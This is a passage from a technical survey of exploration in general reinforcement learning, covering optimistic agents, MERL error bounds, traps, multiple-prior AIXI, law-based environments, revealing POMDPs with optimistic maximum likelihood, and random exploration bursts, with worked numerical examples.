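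The theorem does not bound T, since a false hypothesis might make its first wrong prediction only after a million steps. But a wrong prediction about the distant future hardly affects the value of the agent's current actions, and this yields a bound on the number of bad steps.

Sunehag and Hutter state the bound for unnormalised values, which lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Choose ℓ so that γ^ℓ/(1 − γ) = ε, which means that all rewards more than ℓ steps away are together worth at most ε. If ν\* correctly predicts the next ℓ steps, the agent collects all the reward that ν\* predicts for that time and loses at most the part that comes later. Its value is then at least that of ν\* minus ε, which is at least V⋆(μ, h) − ε. The gap to the optimum can therefore exceed ε only during the ℓ steps before a contradiction of the current hypothesis. There are fewer than |M| such contradictions, where |M|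 is the number of environments in the class. Since ℓ is at most ln(1/(ε(1 − γ)))/(1 − γ), the number of steps with a gap above ε is at most

|M| · ln(1/(ε(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ).

With 10 environments, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 (1% of the highest possible value), each environment contributes ln(100)/0.1, or about 46 steps, so the bound is about 460. In 2015, Sunehag and Hutter replaced |M| with |M| − 1, because the agent never deletes the true environment. This lowers the bound to about 414. With ε = 0.01, the original bound rises only to about 690. The bound goes to infinity as ε goes to 0, so the proof that the gap eventually becomes exactly 0 is still needed.

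The bound is proportional to the number of environments, and in general no agent can avoid this. Consider N arms, of which one always pays 1 and the others always pay 0, with one environment for each possible position of the good arm. Each failure rules out only one environment, so whatever order a deterministic agent tries the arms in, the good arm may be last, and the agent then makes N − 1 errors.

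### Stochastic environments

When rewards are random, a false hypothesis may give positive probability to everything that happens, so no single observation refutes it. The stochastic version of the optimistic agent deletes an environment ν once

ν(h) / max ν′(h) < z,

where the maximum is over all environments ν′ in the class and z is a threshold between 0 and 1 that the designer fixes in advance. The agent chooses the most favourable remaining environment afresh at every step, because chance events can make a hypothesis less favourable without discrediting it.

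Suppose arm A always pays 0.55, and arm B pays 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The class also contains a false environment in which B pays 1 with probability 0.6. The optimist pulls B, since 0.6 is more than 0.55. Each pull lowers the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the false environment and the true one by about 0.02 on average. With z = 0.01, the agent needs roughly 230 pulls to delete the false environment, after which it moves to arm A. With z = 0.001, it needs roughly 340.

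A low threshold is safer because deletion is permanent. If B really gave a reward with probability 0.6, a run of bad luck could make the agent delete the true environment. It would then stay with A and never gather the evidence that could correct the mistake.

The guarantee therefore holds only with a certain probability. With probability at least 1 − z(|M| − 1), there is for every ε > 0 a step after which the gap to the optimum stays below ε. To see where this probability comes from, take a false environment ν and follow the ratio ν(h)/μ(h), which starts at 1. A percept x multiplies it by ν(x)/μ(x), and the expected value of this factor in the true environment is

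Σ μ(x) · ν(x)/μ(x) = Σ ν(x) ≤ 1,

where the sums run over the percepts that are possible in μ. The ratio thus behaves like the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 and has no advantage in any bet. Such a gambler has a probability of at most z of ever reaching 1/z, since otherwise the expected capital would be more than 1. This is Doob's martingale inequality. The agent deletes μ only if the ratio for one of the other |M| − 1 environments exceeds 1/z, and adding up their probabilities gives at most z(|M| − 1). For 10 environments and z = 0.01, this is 9 per cent. (The last line of the published proof gives z(|M| − 1) as the probability that μ remains in the class, which is a misprint for 1 − z(|M| − 1).)

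The rest of the proof resembles the deterministic case. With probability 1, for each ν, either the ratio tends to 0 and the agent eventually deletes ν, or the forecasts of ν and μ merge along the agent's path. After the last deletion, the values of the agent's policy in the remaining environments therefore converge to one another, and the highest optimal value among these environments is at least V⋆(μ, h).

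But the agent may use a different environment at each step and so never carry out any single plan. Sunehag and Hutter supply the missing argument in their 2015 paper by constructing an environment that, after each history, behaves like the one the agent is using at that point. Whenever the agent switches, it moves to an environment with at least as high a value, so its policy is worth at least as much in the constructed environment as the best plan it started with. The remaining environments nearly agree along the agent's path, so the policy's value in the constructed environment is close to its value in μ.

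### MERL: exploring where the hypotheses disagree

This proof does not bound the time the agent needs. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, obtained a finite bound for stochastic environments with a different agent, Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning (MERL). MERL switches explicitly between exploration and exploitation instead of relying on optimism.

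At each step, MERL evaluates the optimal policy of every remaining environment over the next d steps, where d is about one effective horizon. It finds the policy whose value differs most between two remaining environments. If the difference exceeds ε/4, MERL follows that policy for d steps to find out which of the two environments is wrong. Otherwise it takes one step of the optimal policy for the first environment on its list. This policy is within 5ε/8 of the optimum, because cutting off the value after d steps adds an error of at most ε/8, and using the wrong environment adds at most ε/4 each for the chosen policy and the truly optimal one.

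Agents for Markov decision processes usually test a hypothesis by comparing its transition probabilities with observed frequencies. This is impossible in a general environment because no history occurs twice, so MERL compares predicted and actual returns instead. If the true environment is still in the class, the true expected return lies between the higher and the lower prediction, so at least one prediction is wrong by more than ε/8. MERL keeps a running total for each environment. It adds the prediction minus the return when the environment made the higher prediction, and the return minus the prediction when it made the lower one. For the true environment these amounts average 0, so its total after n tests is typically of order √n, while the total for an environment that is often wrong grows in proportion to n. MERL deletes an environment when its total exceeds a limit slightly larger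 than √n.

The proof is difficult because a test does not reveal which of the two predictions was wrong, so an environment may take part in many tests in which the other environment's prediction was wrong. Lattimore and colleagues use a counting argument to show that the total number of exploration phases is still linear in the number N of environments, up to logarithmic factors. They must also account for steps at which MERL follows a good policy but is about to switch to an exploration phase. There cannot be many such steps, because a high chance of exploration soon leads to actual exploration.

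With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of steps with a gap above ε is at most of order

N / (ε²(1 − γ)³) · ln²(N / (δε(1 − γ))),

if one drops smaller logarithmic factors. The explicit constants are enormous. For the earlier example of 10 environments, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, with δ = 0.05, they give several times 10¹⁵ steps, compared with 460 for deterministic environments. Planning is also expensive, since computing an optimal policy can take time exponential in the horizon.

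No algorithm can do better on every class by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Lattimore and colleagues prove this with a class of N Markov decision processes, each with four states and N actions. In the kth process, action k is the best choice in one state, where it raises the probability of a good outcome by ε(1 − γ). To detect such a small advantage, an agent must try each action on the order of 1/(ε²(1 − γ)²) times, and each trial lasts about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Every algorithm therefore needs at least on the order of N/(ε²(1 − γ)³) · ln(1/δ) steps in some member of the class.

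Sunehag and Hutter object that MERL investigates whatever is most uncertain, whether or not it is worth knowing, such as an option whose return lies between 0 and 0.3 when another guarantees 0.9. The example does not quite fit MERL, because its pseudocode restricts it to policies that are optimal in some remaining environment, which rules out the poor option. But the objection holds if the example is changed slightly. Suppose option X returns either 0 or 0.91, option Y returns either 0.9 or 1, and in one of the environments X returns 0.91 and Y returns 0.9. MERL tests X first, because its return varies most across the environments. An optimist tries Y first and, if Y returns 1, never has a reason to try X.

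Sunehag and Hutter therefore combine MERL's test for deleting environments with an optimistic choice of action. For γ = 0, where the agent cares only about the next reward, they show that this agent makes at most on the order of N/ε² errors, up to logarithmic factors. They conjecture, without proof, that it also matches MERL's bound for every other γ below 1.

### From finite to compact classes

Most classes of interest are infinite, if only because probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1. An infinite class may still be compact, in which case finitely many balls of any given radius, however small, cover it. Lattimore and colleagues define the distance between two environments as the largest difference in value that any policy can have in them after any history. They then extend MERL to test balls instead of single environments. MERL scores each ball by the environment in it that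 best fits the returns, so it is unlikely to discard the ball that contains the true environment. With N balls of radius ε, the bound is the same as for N environments, except that it counts steps with a gap above 2ε.

The number of balls can be very large. For k arms that each pay 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise, a cover of radius 0.01 needs at least 50ᵏ balls if values are normalised. That is 2,500 balls for two arms and more than 300 million for five. But an agent can learn about each arm separately, so the difficulty of learning grows much more slowly. Similarly, in finite Markov decision processes, the cover makes MERL's bound exponential in the number of states, while known algorithms need at most quadratically many steps. Learning about one state rules out many environments at once, and a bound that counts environments does not reflect this. Sunehag and Hutter later obtained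 better bounds by describing environments as combinations of shared laws.

For the optimistic agent, Sunehag and Hutter use a different distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two environments assign to any future event. Over an infinite future, even two coins that land heads with probability 0.5 and 0.501 are at the maximum distance of 1, because the long-run frequency of heads distinguishes them with certainty. So although Sunehag and Hutter name Markov decision processes with a fixed number of states as an example of a compact class, this class is compact under the value distance but not under this one.

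The likelihood threshold also fails for an infinite class. The argument for it adds up a probability z for each false environment, which gives no useful bound when there are infinitely many. An agent with a fixed threshold can actually go wrong in this case. For a coin of unknown bias, the bias that fits the data best will eventually outscore the true one by any fixed factor, and the agent would then eliminate the true one.

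Sunehag and Hutter address this with a confidence radius rₜ. At step t, the agent considers every environment within rₜ of one that passes the threshold test. The radius must shrink to 0 with probability 1, but slowly enough that the true environment always remains in the enlarged set with some probability p. If such a radius exists, and if the likelihood ratios of all environments in the class converge with probability 1, then with probability p, for every ε > 0, the gap eventually stays below ε. Because the class is compact, there is a finite time by which all environments that are not close to one whose forecasts merge with those of μ have been removed.

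One has to find the radius separately for each class, because the theorem does not supply it. For ergodic Markov decision processes, Sunehag and Hutter suggest using the longest confidence interval for any transition probability, which shrinks to 0 if the agent takes every action in every state infinitely often. If the agent stops trying some action, the interval for that action stops shrinking and the construction fails.

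### The arm that is always about to pay

Without compactness, optimism can fail completely. An example is the class of environments ν₀, ν₁, ν₂, … in which arm A always gives reward 1/2. In νₖ with k ≥ 1, arm B gives reward 1 from step k onwards and 0 before that, while in ν₀ it always gives 0. A Bayes-optimal agent in this class eventually stops choosing B, perhaps too early. If ν₀ is the true environment, an optimistic agent chooses B forever and gets no reward.

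At the first step, the most favourable hypothesis is ν₁, in which B gives reward 1 from the start. The agent pulls B, receives 0 and deletes ν₁. The most favourable hypothesis is then ν₂, in which B gives reward 1 from the second step onwards. The agent pulls B again, receives 0 and deletes ν₂. This continues forever, and at every step the agent gets 0 when it could have had 1/2. Each hypothesis fails after one step, as the method requires, but there is always another to replace it. The first step of the proof for finite classes fails here because there is no last deletion.

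The class is not compact. At step k, the policy of always pulling B has a normalised value of 1 in νₖ, at most γ in every νₙ with n > k, and 0 in ν₀. Any two environments are therefore at least 1 − γ apart, so finitely many small balls cannot cover the class.

Other agents do better in this class. Trying B at ever longer intervals achieves weak optimality. An agent that tries B with probability 1/t at step t until B yields a reward is even strongly optimal, which no deterministic agent can be. Its chance of wasting a step on B tends to 0, yet if B never yields a reward, it tries B infinitely often with probability 1. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) later achieved strong optimality in the class of all computable stochastic environments, using an agent that has a bounded horizon and explores at random. Sunehag and Hutter instead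 kept optimism and let the set of hypotheses grow gradually.

Finite error bounds are harder to extend, and no agent has one for the class of all environments. Lattimore and colleagues point out that for every policy, this class contains an environment in which the policy errs infinitely often.

### Optimism at a trap

An optimistic agent enters a trap whenever doing so leads to the highest reward under one of its remaining hypotheses. Suppose that arm A always gives a reward of 1/2 and that the class contains 100 environments. The first pull of arm B leads to heaven in one of them and to hell in the other 99. The optimistic agent pulls B immediately. MERL does too, because the environments differ most in the value of B. If B leads to hell, the pull counts as a single error, and all the guarantees still hold.

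Sunehag and Hutter remark that an agent that can destroy itself can ensure that it never errs again by doing so. Lattimore and colleagues note that in some classes the agent with the fewest errors would head straight for a trap, and they attribute this to the criterion. Error bounds are more meaningful in environments where the best attainable value is the same after every possible history, so that no mistake is permanent.

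For other environments, Sunehag and Hutter suggest adding a pessimistic filter before the optimistic choice. The agent first rules out every action that would lead to disaster in at least one environment of its class, then chooses optimistically among the rest. The error bounds apply to the environments without the forbidden actions. In the example with 100 environments, the filter forbids B, and the agent safely collects 1/2 at every step. If B in fact leads to heaven, the agent gives up half of the possible reward forever and never finds out, because it can rule out the 99 environments with a hell only by pulling B.

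Sunehag and Hutter only sketch this proposal and prove no theorem about the filter. They also note that it fails in the original heaven-and-hell example, where each of the two actions leads to hell in one of the two environments. The filter forbids both actions, so the agent has to choose between them as before.

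## Optimism with several priors, infinite classes and structured hidden states

Sunehag and Hutter (2015) argue that the usual standards of rationality in decision theory are too strict for an agent that has to learn. Under those standards, it is irrational to act on the most favourable hypothesis however improbable it is. They replace these standards with weaker ones that permit such optimism.

### Axioms for accepting bets

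Suppose that an unknown symbol can take m values. A bet on it is a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₘ), where xᵢ is the reward, possibly negative, if the symbol has value i. The strict axioms concern which bets an agent accepts and which it rejects:

- For every bet, the agent is willing to accept it, to reject it, or to do either.
- It is willing to accept x exactly when it is willing to reject −x, the other side of the same bet.
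- If it accepts x and y, it also accepts any sum of positive multiples of them.
- It accepts every bet that is certain to win, and is not willing to reject it.

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, proved from nearly the same axioms that such an agent behaves as if it had a single probability distribution p. It accepts a bet x if Σ pᵢxᵢ is positive and rejects it if the sum is negative. In the proof, the accepted bets form a convex cone, the rejected bets form its mirror image, and together they fill the whole space, so a plane through the origin separates them. The direction perpendicular to this plane gives the probabilities. A policy is also a bet, whose outcomes are the possible histories and whose rewards are their discounted returns, so an agent that satisfies the strict axioms when it chooses policies is Bayes-optimal for some single prior.

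The relaxed axioms drop half of the second condition. An agent that rejects x must still accept −x, but it may now accept both. The third condition applies to rejected bets instead of accepted ones, and the agent must reject every bet that is certain to lose. Sunehag and Hutter show that such an agent has a set of probability distributions and accepts a bet if its expected reward is positive under at least one of them. Among several bets, it can choose optimistically by taking the one whose best expected reward across the set is highest. An agent that required a positive expected reward under every distribution would be pessimistic.

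The strict version prevents an agent from accepting bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose an agent's set contains the probabilities 0.4 and 0.6 for heads, and for a fee of 0.1 it can win 1 on heads and lose 1 on tails. With probability 0.6 for heads, the bet has an expected value of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the agent accepts. It would also accept the opposite bet for the same fee, and the two together are certain to lose 0.2. Sunehag and Hutter reply that their agent does not take several bets at once. They add that an agent may see an outcome only if it accepts the bet, so a bet that looks poor can be worth accepting for what the agent learns.

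A Bayesian with a long enough horizon takes the value of learning into account, so Sunehag and Hutter recommend the strict axioms for agents that can plan their whole lives and the relaxed ones for agents that cannot. In the two-armed slot machine example, if the untried arm has a prior probability of 0.05 of being good, trying it is worthwhile for γ = 0.99 but not for γ = 0.9. If the designer cares about the longer horizon but the agent can only compute plans for the shorter one, a Bayesian agent refuses an experiment that the designer would want. Optimism corrects this, but crudely, since an optimist would try the arm even if the probability were one in a million.

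### Pure exploration and the unread sign

Sunehag and Hutter consider it irrational to explore merely to reduce uncertainty. Suppose one option has a return somewhere in [0, 0.3] and another in [0.7, 0.8]. The first is more uncertain, but its best case is worse than the other's worst case, so there is no point in trying it. But they think it reasonable to prefer an option in [0.2, 0.85] to both. A strict Bayesian with uniform beliefs over these intervals would instead choose the option in [0.7, 0.8], because its expected return is 0.75, compared with 0.525 for the option in [0.2, 0.85]. They classify MERL and BayesExp, which has separate exploration phases, as irrational.

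The example is convincing as long as each option provides information only about itself. (With all three options available, an agent that seeks uncertainty also picks [0.2, 0.85], the widest interval.) But an action can have a poor return and still show the agent where to find a better one. For example, an agent might face 100 doors, one of which always gives a reward of 1 while the others always give 0, and a sign that shows the number of the good door. Reading the sign takes one step and gives a reward of 0. With γ = 0.99, reading the sign and then using the good door has a value of 0.99 in every environment.

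An optimist never reads the sign, because it evaluates each plan under a single hypothesis, which already specifies where the good door is. Under the hypothesis that the first door is the good one, opening it is worth 1, which is more than the 0.99 from reading the sign first. If that door gives reward 0, the optimist opens the next one for the same reason. When every position is equally likely, this search is worth only about 0.63 on average, whereas a Bayesian with a uniform prior reads the sign at once.

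The relaxed axioms also allow reading the sign. Reading it is better than trying the doors in some fixed order in 98 of the 100 environments, and the axioms would allow the preference even if it were better in only one. They exclude only choices that are worse under every hypothesis, such as the option in [0, 0.3]. So the objection to pure exploration is right about wasteful experiments, but it does not show that every separate exploration phase is a mistake.

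### AIXI with several priors

Since no universal prior stands out as the right one for AIXI, Sunehag and Hutter give the agent a finite set Ξ of mixtures, for example one for each of several programming languages that the designer considers natural. After each history h, the agent finds

max over π and over ξ in Ξ of V(π, ξ, h)

and takes the first action of the maximising policy. It updates every mixture on the history but never deletes one.

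If Ξ contains a single mixture, the agent is ordinary AIXI. Adding a dogmatic prior, under which the agent risks hell if it leaves a particular policy, would do no harm if Ξ also contains the mixture ξ from which that prior was built. No policy has a higher value under the dogmatic prior than under ξ, so the maximum can always be attained without the dogmatic prior.

The theorem has two conditions. First, every ξ in Ξ must dominate the true environment μ, meaning that ξ(h) ≥ c · μ(h) for some constant c > 0 and all histories h. Second, with probability 1, from some time on, at least one ξ in Ξ must be optimistic at each step, meaning that V⋆(ξ, h) ≥ V⋆(μ, h), though it need not be the same ξ every time. Then, with probability 1, the gap between the agent's value and the optimum tends to 0.

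For a single mixture, the proof uses domination, which makes the forecasts of ξ and μ merge along the agent's path. The agent's value in μ is therefore eventually within ε of the value it expects, V⋆(ξ, h), which is at least V⋆(μ, h) by the second condition. With several mixtures, the agent may switch between them, and the proof uses the same constructed environment as for the optimistic agent with a finite stochastic class.

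Domination is easy to ensure, since any mixture that gives μ a positive weight dominates μ. The second condition is much harder to check because it compares the agent's expectations with the best value available in an environment the agent does not know, on the histories that the agent itself will produce. In the two-arm example with γ = 0.9, if the agent has two priors under which the untried arm is good with probability 0.02 and 0.05, neither makes the arm worth trying. If the arm is in fact good, the expected value under both mixtures stays at 0.5 forever while 1 is available, so the condition fails. If the first prior's probability is 0.2 instead of 0.02, trying the arm is worth 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.56 under that prior, so the agent tries it, learns the truth, and the condition holds from then on. Verifying the condition in this case requires first working out that the agent will explore.

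A universal prior cannot guarantee the second condition in general. The agent is deterministic, and no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. Universal priors dominate all of these environments, so for any finite set of universal priors, the second condition must fail in some of them.

A designer can sometimes make a Bayesian agent optimistic in a particular environment by adding a very rewarding environment to its prior. Sunehag and Hutter describe a row of six squares. The agent starts on the first, where the reward is 0. The next four give −1 per step, and the last gives +1 in one environment and −1 in the other. With equal weights and γ = 0.9, walking to the end, and returning if the last square gives −1, is worth about −0.15, so a Bayesian agent stays where it is. If the designer adds a third environment, in which the last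 square gives 100, and assigns it a weight of 0.01, the walk is worth about +0.5 and the agent makes it. This is the opposite effect to that of a dogmatic prior, which deters an agent with an imaginary hell. In a world with traps, the imaginary reward could lead the agent into one.

### Environments built from laws

The error bounds for finite classes grow in proportion to the number of environments, which can be enormous. Sunehag and Hutter reduce this number by describing environments as combinations of simpler rules, called laws. They treat each percept as a list of features, one of which is the reward. A law takes the history and the latest action and predicts some of the features. A set of laws defines an environment if, for every history and action, each feature is predicted by at least one law and no two laws disagree.

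In their example, the percept consists of constant binary features. For each feature, one law predicts 0 and another predicts 1, so 20 features give 40 laws, which generate 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 environments. The example only illustrates the counting, because the first percept reveals every feature. Replacing the features with 20 levers makes it a real learning problem with the same number of laws and environments. Each lever always gives reward 1 or always gives reward 0, and the agent sees only the result of the lever it pulls.

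Whenever an observation contradicts an environment, it contradicts at least one of the environment's laws, and the agent can delete that law and every environment that uses it. Let L be the number of laws and l the smallest number of laws that defines an environment. At least l laws always remain, so contradictions can occur on at most L − l steps. The earlier bound on the number of errors in deterministic environments therefore holds with L − l in place of |M| − 1.

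For the levers, L − l = 20. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 920 steps, whereas a bound based on the number of environments is about 48 million steps.

The agent behaves the same under both counts, since an environment survives exactly when all its laws do. The laws improve the proof and reduce the amount of information the agent must store. They do not help in every class. For example, if exactly one of N arms is good, an agent may still have to try nearly all of them. The theorem also covers only deterministic laws that never conflict within an environment. If a law could sometimes be wrong in an environment that used it, a contradiction would not justify deleting the law.

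### Adding hypotheses gradually

With infinitely many hypotheses, an optimist can fail completely, as it does in the class where arm B might start giving reward at any step. Sunehag and Hutter avoid this by starting the agent with a finite set of environments and letting it add more from a numbered list.

A budget N(t), which grows without limit, controls how quickly the agent adds environments to its set of hypotheses. The agent counts the steps at which its current hypotheses disagree by more than ε about the value of the policy it is about to follow. When this count is below N(t), it adds the next environment on the list. The agent uses disagreement because it can observe it, unlike its actual errors. If the set contains the true environment and all hypotheses agree on the chosen policy's value, the policy is close to optimal.

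Sunehag and Hutter state the theorems for γ = 0, where only the next reward matters. For deterministic environments, with a limit of N(t) on the number of hypotheses added by step t, the number of errors up to step t is at most

N(t) + C,

where C is the step at which the agent adds the true environment. If N(t)/t tends to 0, the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal. In the class with arm B, each new hypothesis can cause at most one wasted pull, so with N(t) = √t the agent wastes at most about 1,000 pulls in a million steps.

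The budget affects the two terms in opposite directions. If the true environment is number 100 on the list, an agent with N(t) = √t reaches it around step 10,000 and makes at most about 11,000 errors by step 1,000,000. With N(t) = log₂ t, later errors are far rarer, but the agent does not reach the true environment until about step 10³⁰. No budget is best for every position on the list, and the agent can't stop adding hypotheses when it reaches the right one, because it normally can't tell that it has. For γ > 0, each addition can also cause errors in the steps just before it, since a new hypothesis may interrupt a plan that was still going well.

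The result for stochastic environments is weaker. The hypotheses are mixtures that dominate the true environment, and at least one must always be optimistic for it. The agent eventually adds every hypothesis on the list, and its errors exceed the number of disagreements by at most a constant. But nobody has bounded how long disagreement lasts after an addition, so the theorem does not show that the average number of errors tends to 0.

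### Hidden states that leave traces

Laws are one kind of structure that lets an agent rule out many environments at once. A more widely studied kind is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which has a finite number S of hidden states, A actions and O possible observations. The current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, and the state determines the probabilities of the observations. The agent sees only the observations, so its best action can depend on the whole history.

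Most work on optimism in POMDPs assumes that the agent plays many episodes of H steps each, and that the environment returns to its initial distribution of states after each one. This reset removes permanent traps. In the heaven-and-hell example, an agent that chose hell would lose one episode and then choose correctly from then on, so regret against the best policy becomes a fair measure of learning.

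Even with resets, learning can take exponentially long. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a combination lock, a construction from earlier work. The agent starts each episode of H steps in a good state. At each of the first H − 1 steps, one action keeps it in a good state and any other moves it to a bad state for the rest of the episode. Good and bad states produce the same observations until the final step, when only the good state gives a reward. The agent therefore has to guess the entire sequence, and with 10 actions and 10 such steps there are ten billion sequences. In general, with A actions, any algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows as A to a power proportional to H.

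To exclude such cases, Liu and colleagues require the observations to carry some information about the state. Let 𝕆 be the O × S matrix whose columns are the observation probabilities in each state. The POMDP is α-weakly revealing if the smallest of the S singular values of this matrix is at least α > 0 at every step. This implies that, for any two probability distributions b and b′ over the hidden states,

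‖𝕆b − 𝕆b′‖ ≥ α‖b − b′‖,

where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length. Different beliefs about the state must therefore lead to noticeably different forecasts of the observation. For two states and a sensor that identifies the state correctly with probability q > 1/2, α is 2q − 1. A perfect sensor has α = 1, a sensor that is right 60 per cent of the time has α = 0.2, and a sensor that guesses at random has α = 0. A single observation rarely identifies the state, but enough observations can distinguish any two distributions. The condition requires at least as many possible observations as hidden states.

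### Optimistic maximum likelihood

The algorithm of Liu and colleagues, called OMLE for optimistic maximum likelihood estimation, is close to the optimistic agents described earlier. In each episode it does the following:

1. Among all α-weakly revealing models still in its confidence set, and all policies, find the pair with the highest value.
2. Follow that policy for one episode and record what happens.
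3. Form a new confidence set from all models whose log-likelihood on the data so far is within β of the highest log-likelihood of any model.

With a suitable β, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after k episodes is at most

poly(S, A, O, H, 1/α, log(K/δ)) · √k

for every k up to the planned number of episodes K, where poly stands for a polynomial. The average loss per episode thus falls as 1/√k, and the number of episodes needed for a policy within ε of the optimum is polynomial in all these quantities and in 1/ε.

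The proof starts from the usual argument for optimism. As long as the true model is in the confidence set, the chosen model's value is at least the true optimum. The regret in an episode is therefore at most the difference between the policy's value under the chosen model and its true value. The likelihood condition ensures that the chosen model predicts well under all earlier policies, because its squared errors for them add up to at most a multiple of β. The proof then uses the structure of the class to show that the model also predicts well under the new policy. The probability of a trajectory is a product of matrices of limited size, so a model that fits under enough different policies has little room for error under the next one. In an unstructured class, a model could fit under every earlier policy and still be badly wrong under the next. The factor 1/α enters because small errors in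 forecasting observations can correspond to errors about the hidden states that are up to 1/α times as large.

The likelihood test is the same as that of Sunehag and Hutter's 2012 agent in different notation. That agent's threshold z removes environments whose log-likelihood is more than ln(1/z) below the maximum, so β corresponds to ln(1/z). For a finite class M, a failure probability of δ requires ln(1/z) = ln((|M| − 1)/δ). POMDP models form a continuum, and Liu and colleagues set

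β = c · (H(S²A + SO) · log(SAOHK) + log(K/δ)),

where c is an unspecified constant. The factor H(S²A + SO) is roughly the number of parameters in a model, so the first term plays the part of ln|M| for a fine grid of models. With three states, two actions, three observations, ten steps and a million episodes, β is about 5,100 times c, whereas z = 0.01 corresponds to 4.6. Because β increases with K, the true model remains safe even though the best-fitting model in a continuum gains an ever larger advantage by fitting chance fluctuations. OMLE also recomputes its set from all the data after every episode, so a model can return to it. The 2012 agent never takes back a deletion.

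Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* that the number of episodes needed must grow as 1/α², which matches the best known algorithms. A sensor that is right 51 per cent of the time can therefore require about 100 times as many episodes as one that is right 60 per cent of the time.

All of these bounds are stated in terms of episodes and do not cover computation time. Finding the best policy for a POMDP is intractable in the worst case even when the agent knows the model, and a direct implementation of OMLE takes time exponential in the number of parameters.

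### When the informative action earns nothing

Sometimes the agent can't distinguish the states from a single observation but can from a sequence of m observations, provided it takes the right actions in between. For this m-step version of the condition, Liu and colleagues change the algorithm so that, for each h from 0 to H − m, it follows the optimistic policy for the first h steps of an episode and then acts at random until the end. The number of episodes it needs is polynomial in Aᵐ and the other quantities. An exponential dependence on m is unavoidable, since some of these environments contain a combination lock of length m − 1.

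The random actions serve only to explore, and they reduce the agent's reward. The simplest way to limit this loss is to explore for a fixed number n of episodes and then exploit what the agent has learned. Exploration adds regret on the order of n, and the remaining error of about 1/√n per episode adds about T/√n over T episodes. The total is smallest when n is about T^(2/3), which gives regret of the same order. Chen and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on this growth rate for the m-step condition with m ≥ 2, unless its regret bound is exponential in the horizon. Over a million episodes, T^(2/3) is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T.

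This result is relevant to the charge of irrationality. If the ordinary observations reveal enough, an optimistic agent learns while collecting reward, and its √T regret is better than that of an agent that explores and exploits in separate phases. If the agent has to take special actions to learn about the state, as in the example with the sign and the doors, an explicit exploration phase achieves the best possible growth rate of regret.

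Later work extends the class of tractable environments. *Optimistic MLE* (Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2022) applies the algorithm to systems described by the probabilities of future observations, without any hidden states. It also gives a bound that does not depend on the number of possible observations, which may be infinite. The paper shows that some condition is still necessary, because learning such systems is intractable in general. Sometimes the agent's own actions can ensure that such a condition holds. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) studies agents that can choose to measure the hidden part of the state. If the reward depends only on the observed part, the option to measure guarantees the two-step condition with α = 1, so a polynomial number of episodes is enough.

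### Learning from a single trajectory

An agent in general reinforcement learning cannot reset its environment. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) presents a method that learns from one uninterrupted trajectory by treating the last few actions and observations as the state. The analysis uses filter stability, which roughly means that the agent's initial belief about the hidden state matters less as observations accumulate.

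Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, ask what a high likelihood on a single trajectory reveals about the model itself. For any fixed candidate model, with probability at least 1 − δ,

sum of squared forecast errors ≤ 4 · (g + 2 ln(1/δ)),

where g is the log-likelihood of the true model minus that of the candidate, and the forecast error at each step is the total difference between their probabilities for the next observation. If g is 10 and δ is 0.05, the sum is at most 64, even over a million steps.

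This bound covers only the observations on the path the agent takes. To show that the candidate also gets the states and transitions right, Zhang and colleagues need further conditions. When there are at least as many observations as states, the observations must be weakly revealing, the transitions must preserve enough information about the previous state, and the agent must take every action with at least some minimum probability. The hidden states must also form an ergodic chain under the agent's policy, so that it keeps returning to all of them. An agent that keeps trying every action will eventually enter any trap within reach and never leave. Ergodicity therefore rules out traps, whereas the episodic theorems rely on resets to undo them.

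## Agents that explore to learn which environment they are in

An optimistic agent learns about an option only if that option looks best under some hypothesis. Other agents sometimes explore to learn and otherwise follow the policy that currently seems best. They may never discover a better policy if they explore too little, but too much exploration keeps the average reward lost per step from shrinking to zero.

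### Bursts of random exploration

In 2011 Lattimore and Hutter constructed such an agent for deterministic computable environments and geometric discounting. For simplicity they gave it two actions. The agent has a numbered list of all these environments, for example with the simpler ones first, and at step n it works as follows:

1. It takes as its model the first environment on the list that agrees with the history.
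2. With probability 1/n it starts a burst of exploration that lasts about log n steps.
3. During a burst it chooses each action by a fair coin flip. Otherwise it acts optimally for its model.

The model changes only finitely often, because the agent moves down the list and never passes the true environment μ. It therefore settles on some environment ν, which may be false. Let π_ν and π_μ be the optimal policies for ν and μ, and let h steps carry all but a fraction ε of the discount weight. If ν correctly predicts the next h steps under both policies, then, from the current history,

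V(π_ν, μ) ≥ V(π_ν, ν) − ε ≥ V(π_μ, ν) − ε ≥ V(π_μ, μ) − 2ε.

So whenever π_ν falls short of the optimum by more than 2ε, following at least one of π_μ and π_ν for h steps would refute ν. (The published lemma considers only π_μ, but ν may also give the wrong value for π_ν, and the same argument covers both cases.) A burst of at least h steps follows the right policy with probability at least 2⁻ʰ. If the shortfall exceeded 2ε on a fixed share of steps, infinitely many bursts would start at such steps, and at least one of them would refute ν with probability 1. But nothing refutes ν after the agent has settled on it, so the average shortfall tends to 0.

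The argument works only if each burst lasts a full effective horizon. In the button example, down starts to give reward only after ten presses in a row, so a burst of nine steps cannot reveal it. Since h increases as ε shrinks, no fixed length is enough for every ε. The agent also cannot replace bursts with single exploratory steps, each taken with probability 1/n. It would then explore twice in a row only finitely often, because the probabilities of doing so are about 1/n² and have a finite sum.

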